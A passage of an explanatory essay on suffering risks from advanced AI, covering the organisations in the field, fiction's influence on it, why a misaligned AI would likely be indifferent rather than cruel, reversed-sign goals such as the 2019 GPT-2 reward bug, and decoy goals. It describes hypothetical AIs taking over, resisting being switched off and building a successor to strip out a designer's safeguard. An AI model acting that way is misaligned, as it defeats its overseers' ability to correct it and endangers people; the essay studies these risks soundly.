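DiGiovanni also co-wrote a serious challenge to his own field, *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), with Sylvester Kollin, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé. In the paper, listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, they propose that people should set aside the consequences they are clueless about and decide on the basis of the rest. A donor to a hospital can be fairly confident of helping this year's patients but may have no idea how the gift will affect the distant future, so on this approach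 she should ignore those distant effects. They conclude that the approach favours helping people in the near term over trying to shape the long term. They admit that it can rank options in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A, which many philosophers would regard as a serious flaw.

### The field in 2025 and 2026

The forum entry *S-risk* notes that 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, rated s-risks a "potential highest priority area" in 2022, meaning that they might be one of the world's most pressing problems if people examined them more thoroughly. But very few people work on s-risks full time, and only two small organisations make them a main focus.

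The larger is the Center on Long-Term Risk in London. Its money comes from individual donors and foundations, including Macroscopic Ventures and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The Charity Commission's *Financial history CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK* gives these figures:

| Year | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £3.38 million | £1.72 million |
| 2023 | £3.04 million | £2.01 million |
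| 2024 | £2.31 million | £2.36 million |

Spending in 2024 was roughly a hundred times what it had been ten years earlier, but income had fallen by almost a third in two years. The Center on Long-Term Risk had already cut its planned budget for 2023 by 30 per cent after a funding shortfall, and some staff took voluntary pay cuts. It still had unrestricted reserves of about £2.5 million at the end of 2024, enough for roughly a year.

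The organisation also lost several senior people. Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025, and Mia Taylor, who became research director, left that August. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes a year of transition and asks for $400,000 to hire more researchers. The organisation's experimental work is now on the personas that language models take on, and in mid-2026 it decided to concentrate on malevolent ones. Its theoretical work is on "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how AI systems bargain that leave every party better off, whatever strategies they started with.

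The other organisation, the Center for Reducing Suffering, concentrates on suffering-focused ethics and ways of avoiding the worst futures. According to its *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025), all of its money comes from individual donors, and its past budget was about $125,000 a year. It expected to need at least $200,000 for 2026. It had seven people, equivalent to about five full-time staff, and one of its founders said he did not need a regular salary. Its plans for 2026 included an introductory fellowship and a book by Magnus Vinding on the personal difficulties of trying to reduce suffering.

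On these figures, the two organisations together spend little more than $3 million a year. Total spending on the subject is higher, because researchers elsewhere study AI conflict and other possible causes of s-risks without necessarily using the term. Both groups are trying to recruit through courses and fellowships. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports eight summer research fellows, up from four the year before, but attributes slow progress on bargaining between AI systems to "very limited capacity".

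## What suffering-risk researchers took from fiction

Fiction such as Ellison's stories and *Black Mirror* could have influenced s-risk research in three ways. It may have given researchers the idea, given them examples for explaining an idea they already had, or affected how other people received it.

Good evidence that the idea came from fiction would be a founder naming a story as the starting point, or early essays that depend on one. Finding stories in researchers' talks and essays is enough to show that they took examples from fiction. The effect on audiences is the hardest to establish, because it would require comparing people who met the idea through a story with people who met it without one.

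### Where the founders say the idea came from

Among suffering-risk researchers, Brian Tomasik has given the fullest account of his influences. He mentioned no novel or film in 80,000 Hours' *Interview with Brian Tomasik* (2012), where he traced his concern for suffering to a speech by the activist Ralph Nader that he heard in late 2000. In 2005 he looked up the word "utilitarian" and found that it described how he already thought. Peter Singer's writing then persuaded him that animals can suffer. The philosopher David Pearce encouraged him to put his essays online and gave him a website.

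The interviewer had asked what led Tomasik to care about doing good, not where he got his scenarios, so his silence about fiction proves little. In *Interview with John Lamberton*, Tomasik (2021) did discuss it: "I like fiction, but I almost never read it." He finds nonfiction just as interesting and usually more useful, though he watches films and television while exercising. As a child he found the hunting scenes in nature documentaries thrilling, and he says he didn't begin to understand how horrible violence was until his teens.

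Tomasik's 2011 essay on future suffering also has little fiction in it. In the acknowledgements, he says he was first inspired to write it when Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked him for examples of futures that contain a lot of suffering. The essay starts from a paper by Bostrom about competition driving out human values, and Carl Shulman suggested the idea of suffering subroutines. One of the epigraphs comes from C. S. Lewis, who wrote science fiction as well as theology and hoped that humanity would never leave Earth "to spread its iniquity elsewhere". Tomasik also mentions the strategy game *Total War: Rome II*, but only to say that a detailed simulation of a war would matter far more morally than the simple moves the game calculates.

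The 2012 interview suggests how someone could arrive at the idea of s-risk without fiction. Tomasik had concluded that animal suffering was the most important current issue because so many animals are involved. He counted about 24 billion farm animals alive at any moment and at least a trillion fish killed each year, and there are many times more wild animals than farm animals. A person who keeps asking where most of the suffering is will eventually think about animals on other planets, and then about computers that could run more minds than a planet could feed.

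In their 2016 essay, Althaus and Gloor compared futures that contain vast happiness and some serious suffering to Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", in which a happy city depends on the misery of one child. Le Guin had taken that premise from the philosopher William James, so the example originally came from ethics.

Indirect influence is harder to rule out. Tomasik worries that scientists might simulate evolution on imaginary planets. Such simulations would closely resemble Egan's Autoverse, and by 2007 Egan had condemned anyone who would run one. Both men could have got the idea from computer scientists' experiments with evolving programs. But some of the people whose work Tomasik drew on knew science fiction very well. Yudkowsky admits in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) that he once answered an argument about brain implants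 by protesting that a character in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* had lost most of his hardware, before realising that he was using fiction as evidence.

Someone who can recall a minor character's equipment mid-argument probably got part of his sense of what is possible from novels. Fiction may well have made uploads and simulated worlds familiar to the people around the new field. But there is no good evidence that a story about a tormenting machine started the field, and its founders' statements suggest that it came from ethics, especially the ethics of how people treat animals.

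Ideas also passed from the researchers' circle into fiction. In *Unsong*, a novel that Scott Alexander serialised online from 2015 to 2017, a fictional Peter Singer declares that destroying Hell is the most important task for effective altruists. The Foundational Research Institute was already two years old when the serial began.

### How Daniel used "White Christmas"

The clearest case of a researcher borrowing from fiction is Daniel's 2017 talk at an effective altruism conference in Boston. He asked the audience to imagine human minds stored in small white egg-shaped gadgets and described how Matt breaks Greta's copy, before revealing that the story came from *Black Mirror*. He said it was "virtually certain" that this scenario would not happen, because any future people imagine now is unlikely to happen in precisely that form. But he claimed that many plausible futures resemble it in the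 ways that matter, or are worse.

He also told the audience that the episode does not show an s-risk. Greta's copy is one mind, confined for about six months. If humans have lived about 5 × 10¹² years in total, it would take ten trillion such confinements to equal that time. An s-risk has to go far beyond this, because Daniel defines it relative to all the suffering on Earth so far, including that of animals.

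The episode suited Daniel because Matt hurts Greta's copy only to make her obey. This helps answer a possible objection, that a universe full of suffering is such a specific outcome that somebody would have to aim for it, and hardly anyone would. Daniel agreed that people are very unlikely to build an AI whose final goal is suffering. But agents who compete for the same resources may do terrible things to each other even if all of them dislike suffering. Daniel's real-world examples of suffering without evil intent were most wars and factory farming.

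Daniel used only half of the episode, though. He left out the scene in which a police officer keeps Joe's copy running over Christmas purely as punishment. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* argues that motives like the officer's could be very dangerous. Sadists enjoy inflicting suffering, and fanatics may think it morally good to inflict extreme suffering on wrongdoers, who may include everyone who rejects their ideology. Its examples are concentration camps, the Gulag and hell. If this is right, the scene Daniel left out is as instructive as the one he used, and he was too quick to say that evil intent accounts for only a tiny part of the problem.

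Greta's copy is also an unusual victim because she can argue with Matt. Daniel asked his listeners to consider that the first sentient AIs might be "voiceless", unable to communicate in written language, and that people might then make huge numbers of them suffer without noticing. Such AIs would be hard to write an episode about. Victims in fiction nearly always find some way to speak, and even Ted, who has no mouth, narrates his own story. People who learned about digital suffering from these characters may expect real victims to say that they are suffering.

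### The comparison with Pascal's wager

Daniel said the main thing to remember about the probability of s-risks is that the argument is not Pascal's wager. He objected that the wager relies on one arbitrarily chosen collection of ancient books, which gives no reason to think one kind of hell more probable than another. He said worries about s-risks start from scientific theories and from what people already know about the world.

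S-risks depend on two technologies, artificial sentience and superintelligent AI, that many people expect for unrelated reasons. Daniel concluded that s-risks were not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, and that anyone who worried about extinction but not s-risks had to explain why.

This is a fair answer to the problem of rival gods, a problem that also defeats Roko's basilisk. Factory farms give some reason to think a powerful civilisation might cause suffering by neglect, while there is no comparable reason to expect one religion's hell over another's. The answer is weaker against the complaint that a large enough catastrophe can make any tiny probability seem important. Daniel would have needed an estimate to meet that complaint, but he said only that such reasoning "could in principle" show that the risk was not negligible.

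An AI researcher who commented on the talk online guessed that s-risks were about a hundred times less likely than other existential risks, and that the available remedies were perhaps ten times less effective. By those figures, an s-risk would have to be a thousand times as bad as extinction to deserve the same effort. Many people would reject that ratio, but accepting it does not require giving any weight to one-in-a-trillion chances.

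Daniel also warned against an argument in his own field, that preventing s-risks is the best thing anyone can do because they are the worst risks. He rejected it because it ignores how likely the risks are, how tractable, and how neglected.

### AM as a name for the worst case

Participants in online debates about AI safety from around 2020 used Ellison's machine, AM, as shorthand for outcomes worse than extinction. Yudkowsky had already named the story in a short entry about keeping AI designs well away from such outcomes. In one debate, about errors that would make an AI pursue the opposite of its intended goal, a participant argued that such an error would lead to "I have no mouth, and I must scream" because that was the worst possible result of most attempts at an AI with human values. The same person worried about designs that were not far enough from AM. Another participant replied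 that most errors of this kind would instead produce something broken or bizarre.

Suffering-risk researchers took the outcome from Ellison's story but kept very little of AM's character. Their version of the machine has no grievance against its makers and need not feel trapped, or feel anything. It torments people because of a mistake in its program, and its victims might be everyone alive rather than Ellison's five captives. The researchers drew on engineering to explain how this might happen.

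Using "AM" as a shared name for an AI with reversed goals is convenient and avoids a description of torture, but people who use it assume a particular outcome without giving a reason. Such an AI might torment people in many different ways, or it might kill them, depending on which part of its goals was reversed.

### Why a vivid story makes a poor forecast

Yudkowsky had warned against this habit years earlier. In his 2007 essay, he complained that when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, the first thing he heard more than half the time was a question about the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He called the mistake "generalization from fictional evidence", which means drawing conclusions about the real world from statements someone invented for a story. *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, dates his use of the phrase to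 a talk in 2003.

Yudkowsky argued that people can make this mistake without believing the story, because it still comes easily to mind. He noted that viewers of the *Terminator* films didn't hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, when the machines were supposed to start a nuclear war. But they talked as if the war had happened on another planet much like Earth, and asked whether it would happen here too.

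Novelists make poor forecasters partly because they have to commit to specific details. A forecaster can give a 30 per cent chance that the hero carries a titanium sword and a 20 per cent chance that he carries a crowbar, but a novelist has to choose one. Each such choice makes the story more vivid and less probable. If "White Christmas" depended on twenty independent details, each with an even chance of coming true, the whole story would have about one chance in a million of happening, so Daniel had good reason to say it wouldn't.

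Yudkowsky described the same difficulty in bits. One bit of evidence halves the number of equally likely possibilities, so picking out one future from 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100 bits. After 98 bits only four futures remain, and choosing among them is comparatively easy. Someone who begins by asking whether AI will keep people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has skipped the first 98 bits. So has someone who begins by asking whether a real machine would behave like AM. It would be better to ask what goals an AI might have and which of them would lead to suffering.

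A story can also make people worry too little. *The Matrix* depicts a war between humans and machines, so viewers ask who would win. AM is a machine that hates humans. A reader who decides that machines can't hate may conclude that s-risks are impossible, but most of the routes researchers describe don't require hatred.

Daniel feared the opposite error and expected people to underestimate the danger of s-risks. Psychologists have found that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall an example, and nobody can recall an example of an s-risk. His own first reaction had been that worrying about cosmic suffering was absurd when nobody could send a person to Mars.

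The two warnings are compatible because they describe the same habit. People tend to underestimate the probability of an unprecedented event until a film gives them an example, and then they may overestimate it. A film could correct an estimate that was too low, but the size of the correction would depend on how good the film was, not on the evidence. It might also affect the wrong estimate. An audience that has just watched Greta will find it easier to imagine copied people in household gadgets, but no easier to imagine insects suffering on other planets. Factory farming is a better corrective because it shows what people have done to beings whose suffering they found convenient to ignore.

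In a discussion of the talk, Althaus came closer than Daniel to treating fiction as evidence. To support his point that a utopia needs many things to go right at once, he said it was no coincidence that even an untalented writer can invent a convincing dystopia, while hardly anyone can describe a true utopia in detail. His point does not depend on this evidence, and writers prefer dystopias for a simpler reason: stories need trouble. That trouble need not be the most probable kind. Bostrom, whom Yudkowsky quotes, observed that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning, although this may be much more probable than heroes defeating an invasion.

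### Whether the imagery helps or harms the field

Daniel acknowledged the worry that s-risks were too weird to attract money and support. He replied that ten years earlier nearly everyone had ridiculed the danger from superintelligent AI, dismissed it or compared it to *The Terminator*. By 2017 Bill Gates had endorsed a book that discussed brain emulations and mind crime. This is a single case, chosen because it turned out well, and many other strange ideas never gained support. It is also an awkward precedent for a talk that opened with a television drama, because in Daniel's account the comparison with a film was one of the things holding the subject back.

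Online readers reacted differently to the talk's opening. One stopped before reaching the definition of an s-risk, mainly because generalising from fiction seemed useless, and Daniel responded by adding a paragraph with the definition at the top. Another had seen similar articles before but said this was the first to shake him. A third thought the catchy name had helped and that earlier articles had obscured the point with odd terminology, so the talk's effect may not have been due to *Black Mirror* alone.

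Some of the harshest comments were about a real example, factory farming. Daniel had said that s-risks are roughly as severe but larger in scope. One reader, who considered factory farming an efficient way to produce food, called this "a direct ticket to the loony bin". The conference audience had been easier to convince, and Daniel could point out that the food there was largely vegan. A speaker who used factory farming instead of fiction would still lose some listeners.

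So far, the claim that fiction shaped how people received the field rests on a few comments from people who chose to write them. An experiment could settle part of the question. Researchers could randomly assign people to hear a talk that opened with Greta, battery hens or a plain definition, then ask how likely and how important they thought s-risks were. Nobody seems to have done this.

Tomasik worried about reputation for a different reason. He feared that people who try to reduce suffering might become "a despised group", just as a few violent activists have tarnished other animal advocates. He was thinking mainly of confrontations with people who want to settle space, but depictions of endless torment could also hurt researchers' reputation by making them sound like hellfire preachers. But in 2021 he suggested that artists could make comics, animated videos or short films about subjects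 such as wild animals. Small doses of horror films sometimes motivated him by showing how awful some experiences can be, though he thought watching too many might make a person numb.

The imagery is probably most useful when a speaker uses it to make one limited point, as Daniel did with Matt. AM is a riskier choice for an audience new to the subject. A speaker who starts with AM will have to explain why a real machine probably wouldn't hate anyone, even though the case for taking s-risks seriously doesn't depend on machines hating people.

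## Why a dangerous AI is expected to be indifferent, not cruel

People who warn that AI could kill everyone generally expect it to be indifferent to us, rather than cruel like AM. It would kill people the way a builder kills ants by laying a patio over their nest. Yudkowsky (2006) gave this view its best-known wording in a draft chapter, later published in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008): "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", but it can use your atoms for something else. He was describing a machine that could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal, and would kill people unless that goal took them into account.

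Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the same prediction in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a page of the book's online supplement, describes an AI that is probably indifferent to humanity and kills us "as a side effect or stepping stone" on the way to something else. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares said that if AIs don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

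The argument that a dangerous AI would be indifferent rather than cruel rests on three claims. People hate and take revenge because of how they evolved, and a machine has no such history. Very few of the goals a machine might have are specifically about making humans suffer. And keeping victims alive takes resources that a machine with almost any other goal would use differently.

Someone can accept all this and still doubt the rest of the forecast. According to a critical review in Lawfare, the book's central thesis is unproven because nobody has settled how hard it is to align an AI, whether a misaligned one could overthrow humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. None of these questions is about cruelty. When Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which of Yudkowsky's claims he denied, Caplan (2016) complained about the jargon but agreed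 that AIs are not "automatically nice".

### Intelligence does not determine goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means, and a final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. A machine could therefore be far more intelligent than any human and want only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

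Bostrom argues that a machine clever enough to work out what is morally right might still not do it. He draws on David Hume, who thought that a belief cannot move anyone to act without some desire. But Bostrom doesn't need Hume to be right, because a strong enough desire could override whatever the machine came to believe about morality. He also borrows a character from Derek Parfit, a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight headache on Wednesday. He may be irrational, but he can pursue this strange preference as competently as other people pursue theirs.

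*Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* lists brilliant scientists who did evil things as human evidence, including Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime germ-warfare experiments on prisoners, and the mathematician Ted Kaczynski, who sent people bombs. These examples show that a person can be both brilliant and cruel, though they are too few to show how often the two go together.

Ishii is a reason not to find orthogonality reassuring. If any goal can go with any level of intelligence, a superintelligence that tortures people is as possible as one that counts grains of sand. Bostrom says in a footnote that his thesis is only about which combinations are logically possible, not which would be easy to build. The thesis implies that a sufficiently intelligent machine need not be kind, but it gives no reason to think a cruel one is unlikely.

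A common mistake, which Yudkowsky calls the fallacy of the giant cheesecake, is to assume that an AI will do something because it can. A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, so somebody concludes that the future will be full of them, without giving a reason for the machine to want them. A reader who fears AM because a powerful computer could torment people for 109 years likewise hasn't explained why a computer would want to.

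### Hatred and human evolution

Yudkowsky argues that all humans share the same basic emotions because evolution cannot easily build a complex adaptation that only some members of a species have. If an adaptation needed ten genes and only half the population had each one, just 1 person in 1,024 would have all ten. Anger and disgust occur in every known culture, with the same facial expressions.

Our ancestors never met a powerful intelligence that wasn't human, so they could predict others by imagining themselves in the same position. This habit leads to anthropomorphism, the error of expecting human traits in something that is not human. Yudkowsky's favourite example is the pulp magazine cover on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and never considered whether a giant insect would. In *The Matrix*, the computer program Agent Smith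 seems calm until he tells a prisoner how much humanity disgusts him, and then his face shows human disgust.

People can picture a machine in human terms even when they know it isn't human. In 1996 the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil told people stories about "Uncomp", a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the Earth. The listeners still pictured it in strongly human terms, though less so than a second group who heard similar stories about God. Ellison's readers may accept AM's grudge because they picture AM as a person, and most people would bear a grudge after being buried alive.

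Bostrom thinks even an alien would be easier to understand than an AI. An intelligent alien from a social species might resent free-riders, because its ancestors would have had to cooperate and compete. An artificial mind need not care about such things. AM's whole grievance is that it cannot get out, but Yudkowsky and Soares write, in a passage quoted on a Bucknell University course blog, that an AI would not "share our evolved love of freedom or our evolved fear of death". It might still resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because it could not pursue its goal once it was off.

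In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject some people's argument that AIs will resent working hard without pay and turn on humanity in revenge. Although its conclusion resembles their own, they object that it assumes emotions nobody has shown an AI would have. The chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 without enjoying the game or wanting to prove itself. A human player without those feelings might have given up chess, but Deep Blue's method of finding moves did not depend on them.

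Emulations, digital minds copied from human brains, are the one exception to this argument. Bostrom notes that an emulation might inherit the motives of the person it came from. If someone scanned the brain of Robert Daly, the resentful programmer in "USS Callister", the copy would have his grudges from the start, and any extra intelligence would only make it better at acting on them.

Language models are harder to classify. Nobody copies a brain to make one, but the model learns from a huge amount of writing by people who feel anger and spite. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, another page of the supplement, compares a model to an actress who learns to predict what each of the drunks in a bar will say. She doesn't get drunk, and if she did, her predictions would get worse because she would start to confuse one drunk with another. Similarly, a system could become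 excellent at predicting angry people without becoming angry.

This is a good reason not to infer a feeling from a performance, but not a good reason to feel safe. An actress who plays a murderer with a real knife will kill somebody whether or not she is angry. The supplement accepts that a model which predicts Alice's rage well enough can also imitate it. If such a model controlled machinery while imitating her, its lack of anger would not protect the people nearby.

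Yudkowsky and Soares concede more in *If AIs are trained on human data*, another page of the supplement, where they accept that human ideas may become part of what drives an AI. They think this would help us very little, because caring about people in exactly the right way is a narrow target. That answers people who hope AI will be kind, but an AI could also pick up fragments of human vindictiveness, and its revenge could be horrible even if it didn't closely resemble ours. Researchers can test whether language models pick up malice from their training, and some have begun to.

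### How few goals call for suffering

*Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a short entry by Yudkowsky last updated in 2017, gives the clearest statement of the claim that torment is an improbable goal. Yudkowsky uses "hyperexistential risk" for an AI outcome worse than everyone dying quickly and paperclips filling the universe. He writes that an "I Have No Mouth And I Must Scream" scenario requires an AI that "specifically wants or identifies" particular outcomes of very low value. Most simple goals imply rearranging the universe in a way that merely kills us, so torment is "a much smaller target". He is less sure of this than people who repeat it tend to be, adding in a parenthesis that it at least seems this way, "and we sure hope so".

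An AI is unlikely to end up with the goal of tormenting people partly because that goal is complicated to specify. A goal of making paperclips only has to describe a bent piece of wire, whereas a goal of making people suffer has to include some account of what a person is, what counts as suffering, and how to keep the victim alive and aware. Suppose that this takes 50 more bits to write down, and that each extra bit makes a goal half as likely to arise. A machine with this goal would then be 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times less likely than one with the goal of making paperclips. The figure of 50 is invented, and the real difference might be much larger, but the example shows how a modest amount of extra complexity could make a goal extremely improbable.

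The calculation assumes that the machine has to build the idea of suffering from nothing, but a language model that can discuss torture already has some representation of it. If a system has 100,000 concepts, singling out any one of them takes only about 17 bits, since 2¹⁷ is 131,072, and suffering is no harder to single out than paperclips. Suffering is still one concept among many, but developers don't give all concepts equal attention. They spend much of their effort teaching a system not to hurt people, so harm to people is more likely than most subjects to end up connected with what the system pursues.

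Yudkowsky saw this as a reason to keep some knowledge out of powerful machines. An AI with enough information to identify everything people value also has enough to identify what they would find worst, and a simple error such as a reversed sign might make it pursue that instead. He therefore advised that an early powerful AI should do limited tasks and should not try to learn human values in general. Today's language models learn a great deal about human values from their training text, so developers who build on them have already partly departed from his advice.

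He thought even a tiny chance of torment was worth reducing further. In his view, any AI strong enough to save the world is unavoidably similar to one that would destroy it, much as a calculator that answers 34 is similar to one that answers −34. With extinction, the most engineers can plausibly do is prevent the errors that lead from one design to the other. Because torment is a much rarer kind of outcome, they may also be able to choose designs that are far from any that would cause it.

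### What five captives would cost

The usual example of an indifferent AI is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose it has taken over the Earth and five people are left, as in Ellison's story. It can kill them or keep them alive for 109 years.

A human body contains about 4 grams of iron, so five bodies would yield only enough for 20 one-gram paperclips, which gives the machine little reason to kill them. The food needed to keep them alive matters much more. A person runs on about 100 watts, so five people use 500 watts, or about 1.7 × 10¹² joules over 109 years. Making a gram of steel takes roughly 20,000 joules, so that energy could make about 86 million paperclips. This doesn't include the resources needed to grow the food or guard the prisoners.

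The machine keeps the captives alive only if they add more paperclips than it could make from the resources they use. Their suffering produces no paperclips, and those resources could make at least 86 million, so the machine kills them. AM wants nothing except their torment, so it would keep them alive no matter how many resources that took.

*But why would the AI kill us*, a forum essay, argues that an indifferent AI need not leave people alone and mine only asteroids, because it could take the Earth as well. If it enclosed the Sun to collect all the light, the Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence might also build another, which could become a serious rival, so getting rid of them would be a sensible precaution. AM's five closely guarded captives would pose less of a threat, though Ted's attack in the ice cavern shows that AM could not watch them perfectly.

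The weakness in this argument is that losing 86 million paperclips might be negligible to such a machine. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. An AI that captured all of it would need only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds to collect enough energy to feed five people for 109 years. If *v* is exactly zero, the machine still has no reason to use even that much energy on the captives, but almost any interest in them would outweigh the loss.

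That interest could be kind or cruel. An AI that cared very slightly about people could feed all of them with a tiny share of its resources, although *But why would the AI kill us* argues that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as getting it to share our goals completely. The resources required would deter only an indifferent AI, not one that had somehow acquired a small taste for torment.

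The energy required would not limit such a machine to a few victims either. A trillion captives would need about 10¹⁴ watts, roughly a quarter of a trillionth of the Sun's output. In five years they would together live through 5 × 10¹² years of experience, the earlier estimate for all the people in history combined. Even if growing their food wasted 99 per cent of the energy, the total needed would still be a tiny share of the Sun's output.

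### Suffering that nobody wants

There is therefore a fairly strong case that sadism is an unlikely default, at least for machines that are not copies of people. The main reason is that few goals call for suffering. The effort of keeping victims is a weaker reason, because it would be small for a very powerful AI. But a machine with no interest in causing suffering has no interest in preventing it either. If it enclosed the Sun, billions of people would freeze or starve over weeks or months, and it would use no resources to ease their deaths. Their suffering would be dreadful, but it would end when they died.

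Suffering could last much longer if the machine had a use for beings that feel. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, also from the supplement, imagines an AI that values symmetry and happens to find humans very symmetrical. It would clone the most symmetrical person alive, breed even more symmetrical people, and store them using as few resources as possible, probably in farms. The supplement compares this to how people have treated chickens. Egg producers cared mainly about the number of eggs, so they kept hens in the cheapest conditions, which were extremely unpleasant. Breeders produced meat birds with breasts so heavy that some cannot walk.

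The reasoning is the same as in the paperclip example, except that *v* is now greater than *c*, so the machine keeps its captives and tries to make *c* as small as it can. Space, company and pain relief all add to *c*, so an indifferent machine removes them unless they raise production. An AI could therefore create conditions as bad as those in AM's caverns without wishing anyone harm.

The supplement adds that even this kind of farming would not last forever. Raising cattle for beef takes a lot of land, and companies are already trying to make beef without them. A machine with much better technology would likewise replace its captives with something more efficient. The same applies to *The Matrix*, where machines keep humans in pods to generate electricity even though there are far better ways to do it.

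This indifference gives humans some protection, but not necessarily whatever replaces them. If Tomasik's suffering subroutines were the most efficient way to control a factory, a paperclip maximiser might run them in enormous numbers. Their suffering would not affect its decision, because it would not change the number of paperclips.

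## How torment could arise without a machine built to hate

Very few goals require torment, but an AI could cause it without having been built for it. Its designers could get human values almost right and make one bad mistake. A rival could threaten the people the AI protects and then carry out the threat. Competitive training could teach an AI to value other agents' losses. An AI that worked as intended could also obey a cruel person.

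### Almost the right goals

A near miss is an AI whose goals are close to human values but contain an error that does more harm than a goal unrelated to people would. For example, an AI might learn to prevent deaths but not to care what condition people were in. It would keep them alive through any amount of pain and stop them from killing themselves, as AM does, whereas a paperclip maximiser would let them die.

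The extreme case is a reversed sign. Suppose an AI scores every possible future and works toward the one with the highest score, and its designers have somehow made the scores match human values exactly. If a fault then multiplies every score by −1, the AI works just as competently toward the future people dread most. The table shows this for three outcomes, first with exact values and then with a cruder scale that gives death and anything worse the same score.

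| Outcome | Exact values | Exact values, flipped | Crude scale | Crude scale, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People flourish | +100 | −100 | +100 | −100 |
| Everyone dies and paperclips fill the universe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| People live in torment | −100 | +100 | 0 | 0 |

With exact values, flipping the sign makes the machine choose torment. On the crude scale, the flip leaves paperclips and torment tied for the highest score, so the machine has no reason to prefer torment. In that case people would probably die, because torment requires a more specific outcome.

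To guard against such a flip, Yudkowsky advises not teaching an early powerful AI human values in general. He would instead have the AI avoid all side effects except those its operators approve. If people label examples for it, they should give death and everything worse the same label.

The drawback of the crude scale is that a machine using it does nothing extra to avoid torment, even when its sign is correct. Suppose the machine has to choose between two plans. The first has a 90 per cent chance of flourishing and a 10 per cent chance of torment. The second has an 89 per cent chance of flourishing and an 11 per cent chance of quick extinction. On exact values the plans are worth 80 and 89, so the machine would choose the second. On the crude scale they are worth 90 and 89, so it would choose the first. Yudkowsky's advice makes most sense for an AI that does limited tasks under supervision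 and so rarely faces such a choice.

### A decoy, and why it might not last

Yudkowsky also considered keeping the exact values and adding a decoy. The designers would tell the AI that the worst possible thing is a piece of paper with one particular, very long number written on it. In the table, this paper might score −1,000. If a cosmic ray flipped the sign, the paper would score +1,000, and the AI would fill the universe with copies of it instead of tormenting anyone, which would be no worse than filling the universe with paperclips.

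He thinks this would fail because the AI would remove the decoy. Nobody would write that number by chance, so the AI would realise that the paper could exist only because its own goals mentioned it. Its best way to prevent the paper would be to build a successor whose goals left it out, so the successor would have no decoy.

A possible repair is to choose some harmless event that will happen now and then anyway, so that the AI has a lasting reason to care about it. The designers would have to give the event little enough weight that the AI didn't neglect everything else to prevent it, but enough that the AI would prefer causing it to causing torment after a flip. It isn't clear that one setting could do both.

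In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann is less pessimistic. He suggests that the AI could also care about keeping its modified goals, though he admits that nobody knows how best to arrange this. He also reports the researcher Stuart Armstrong's answer to Robert Miles, who had asked whether any goal leads to good outcomes when maximised without leading to bad ones when minimised. Armstrong proposed picking two excellent futures and scoring one +1, the other −1 and everything else 0. A machine whose goal was flipped would then aim for the second excellent future instead of the first. The designers would still have to describe both futures correctly, which is most of the original problem.

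### The night GPT-2 learned the wrong lesson

Engineers have reversed a sign by accident. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI were training the language model GPT-2 to continue text in ways that people liked. A second model learned to predict people's ratings, and the training rewarded GPT-2 for text that this model rated highly and penalised it for straying too far from natural language.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a code change that accidentally flipped the sign of the reward used to train GPT-2. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty for straying from the original model's text, so GPT-2 kept writing coherent English. Raters had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, and GPT-2 soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed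 only after training had finished. They later suggested giving every rater a way to halt training, like the cord Toyota's assembly workers pull to stop the production line.

By giving explicit text low marks, the raters had in effect set GPT-2's target once the reward was flipped. If they had marked explicit text the same as dull text, the flipped model would not have favored it. The case also supports the view that most such errors would produce something broken, since GPT-2 avoided gibberish only because the bug was unusual.

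The GPT-2 error is much weaker evidence about a superintelligence. GPT-2 could only produce text, and anyone who read a page of it could see that something was wrong. A similar fault in a powerful AI would have to survive testing or occur afterwards. Nobody has built an AI that represents human values exactly, and today's language models don't choose their words from a single list of scores that a stray bit could reverse. Developers could still flip a sign by mistake during training, because they still train models with rewards.

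### Threats that someone carries out

A threat works best when it concerns what the other side most wants to avoid, so the most effective threat against an AI that looks after people may be to hurt people. The agent making the threat need not enjoy suffering, just as a kidnapper who wants a ransom need not enjoy frightening children. It would rather get what it demands than carry out the threat. But if the other side refuses, perhaps because it suspects a bluff, the agent may have a reason to go through with it, because backing down could make its later threats less believable.

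This route to torment exists only if at least one side cares about people, since two paperclip maximisers would threaten each other's paperclips. It is also more plausible than Roko's basilisk, because both parties exist at the same time and can talk to each other.

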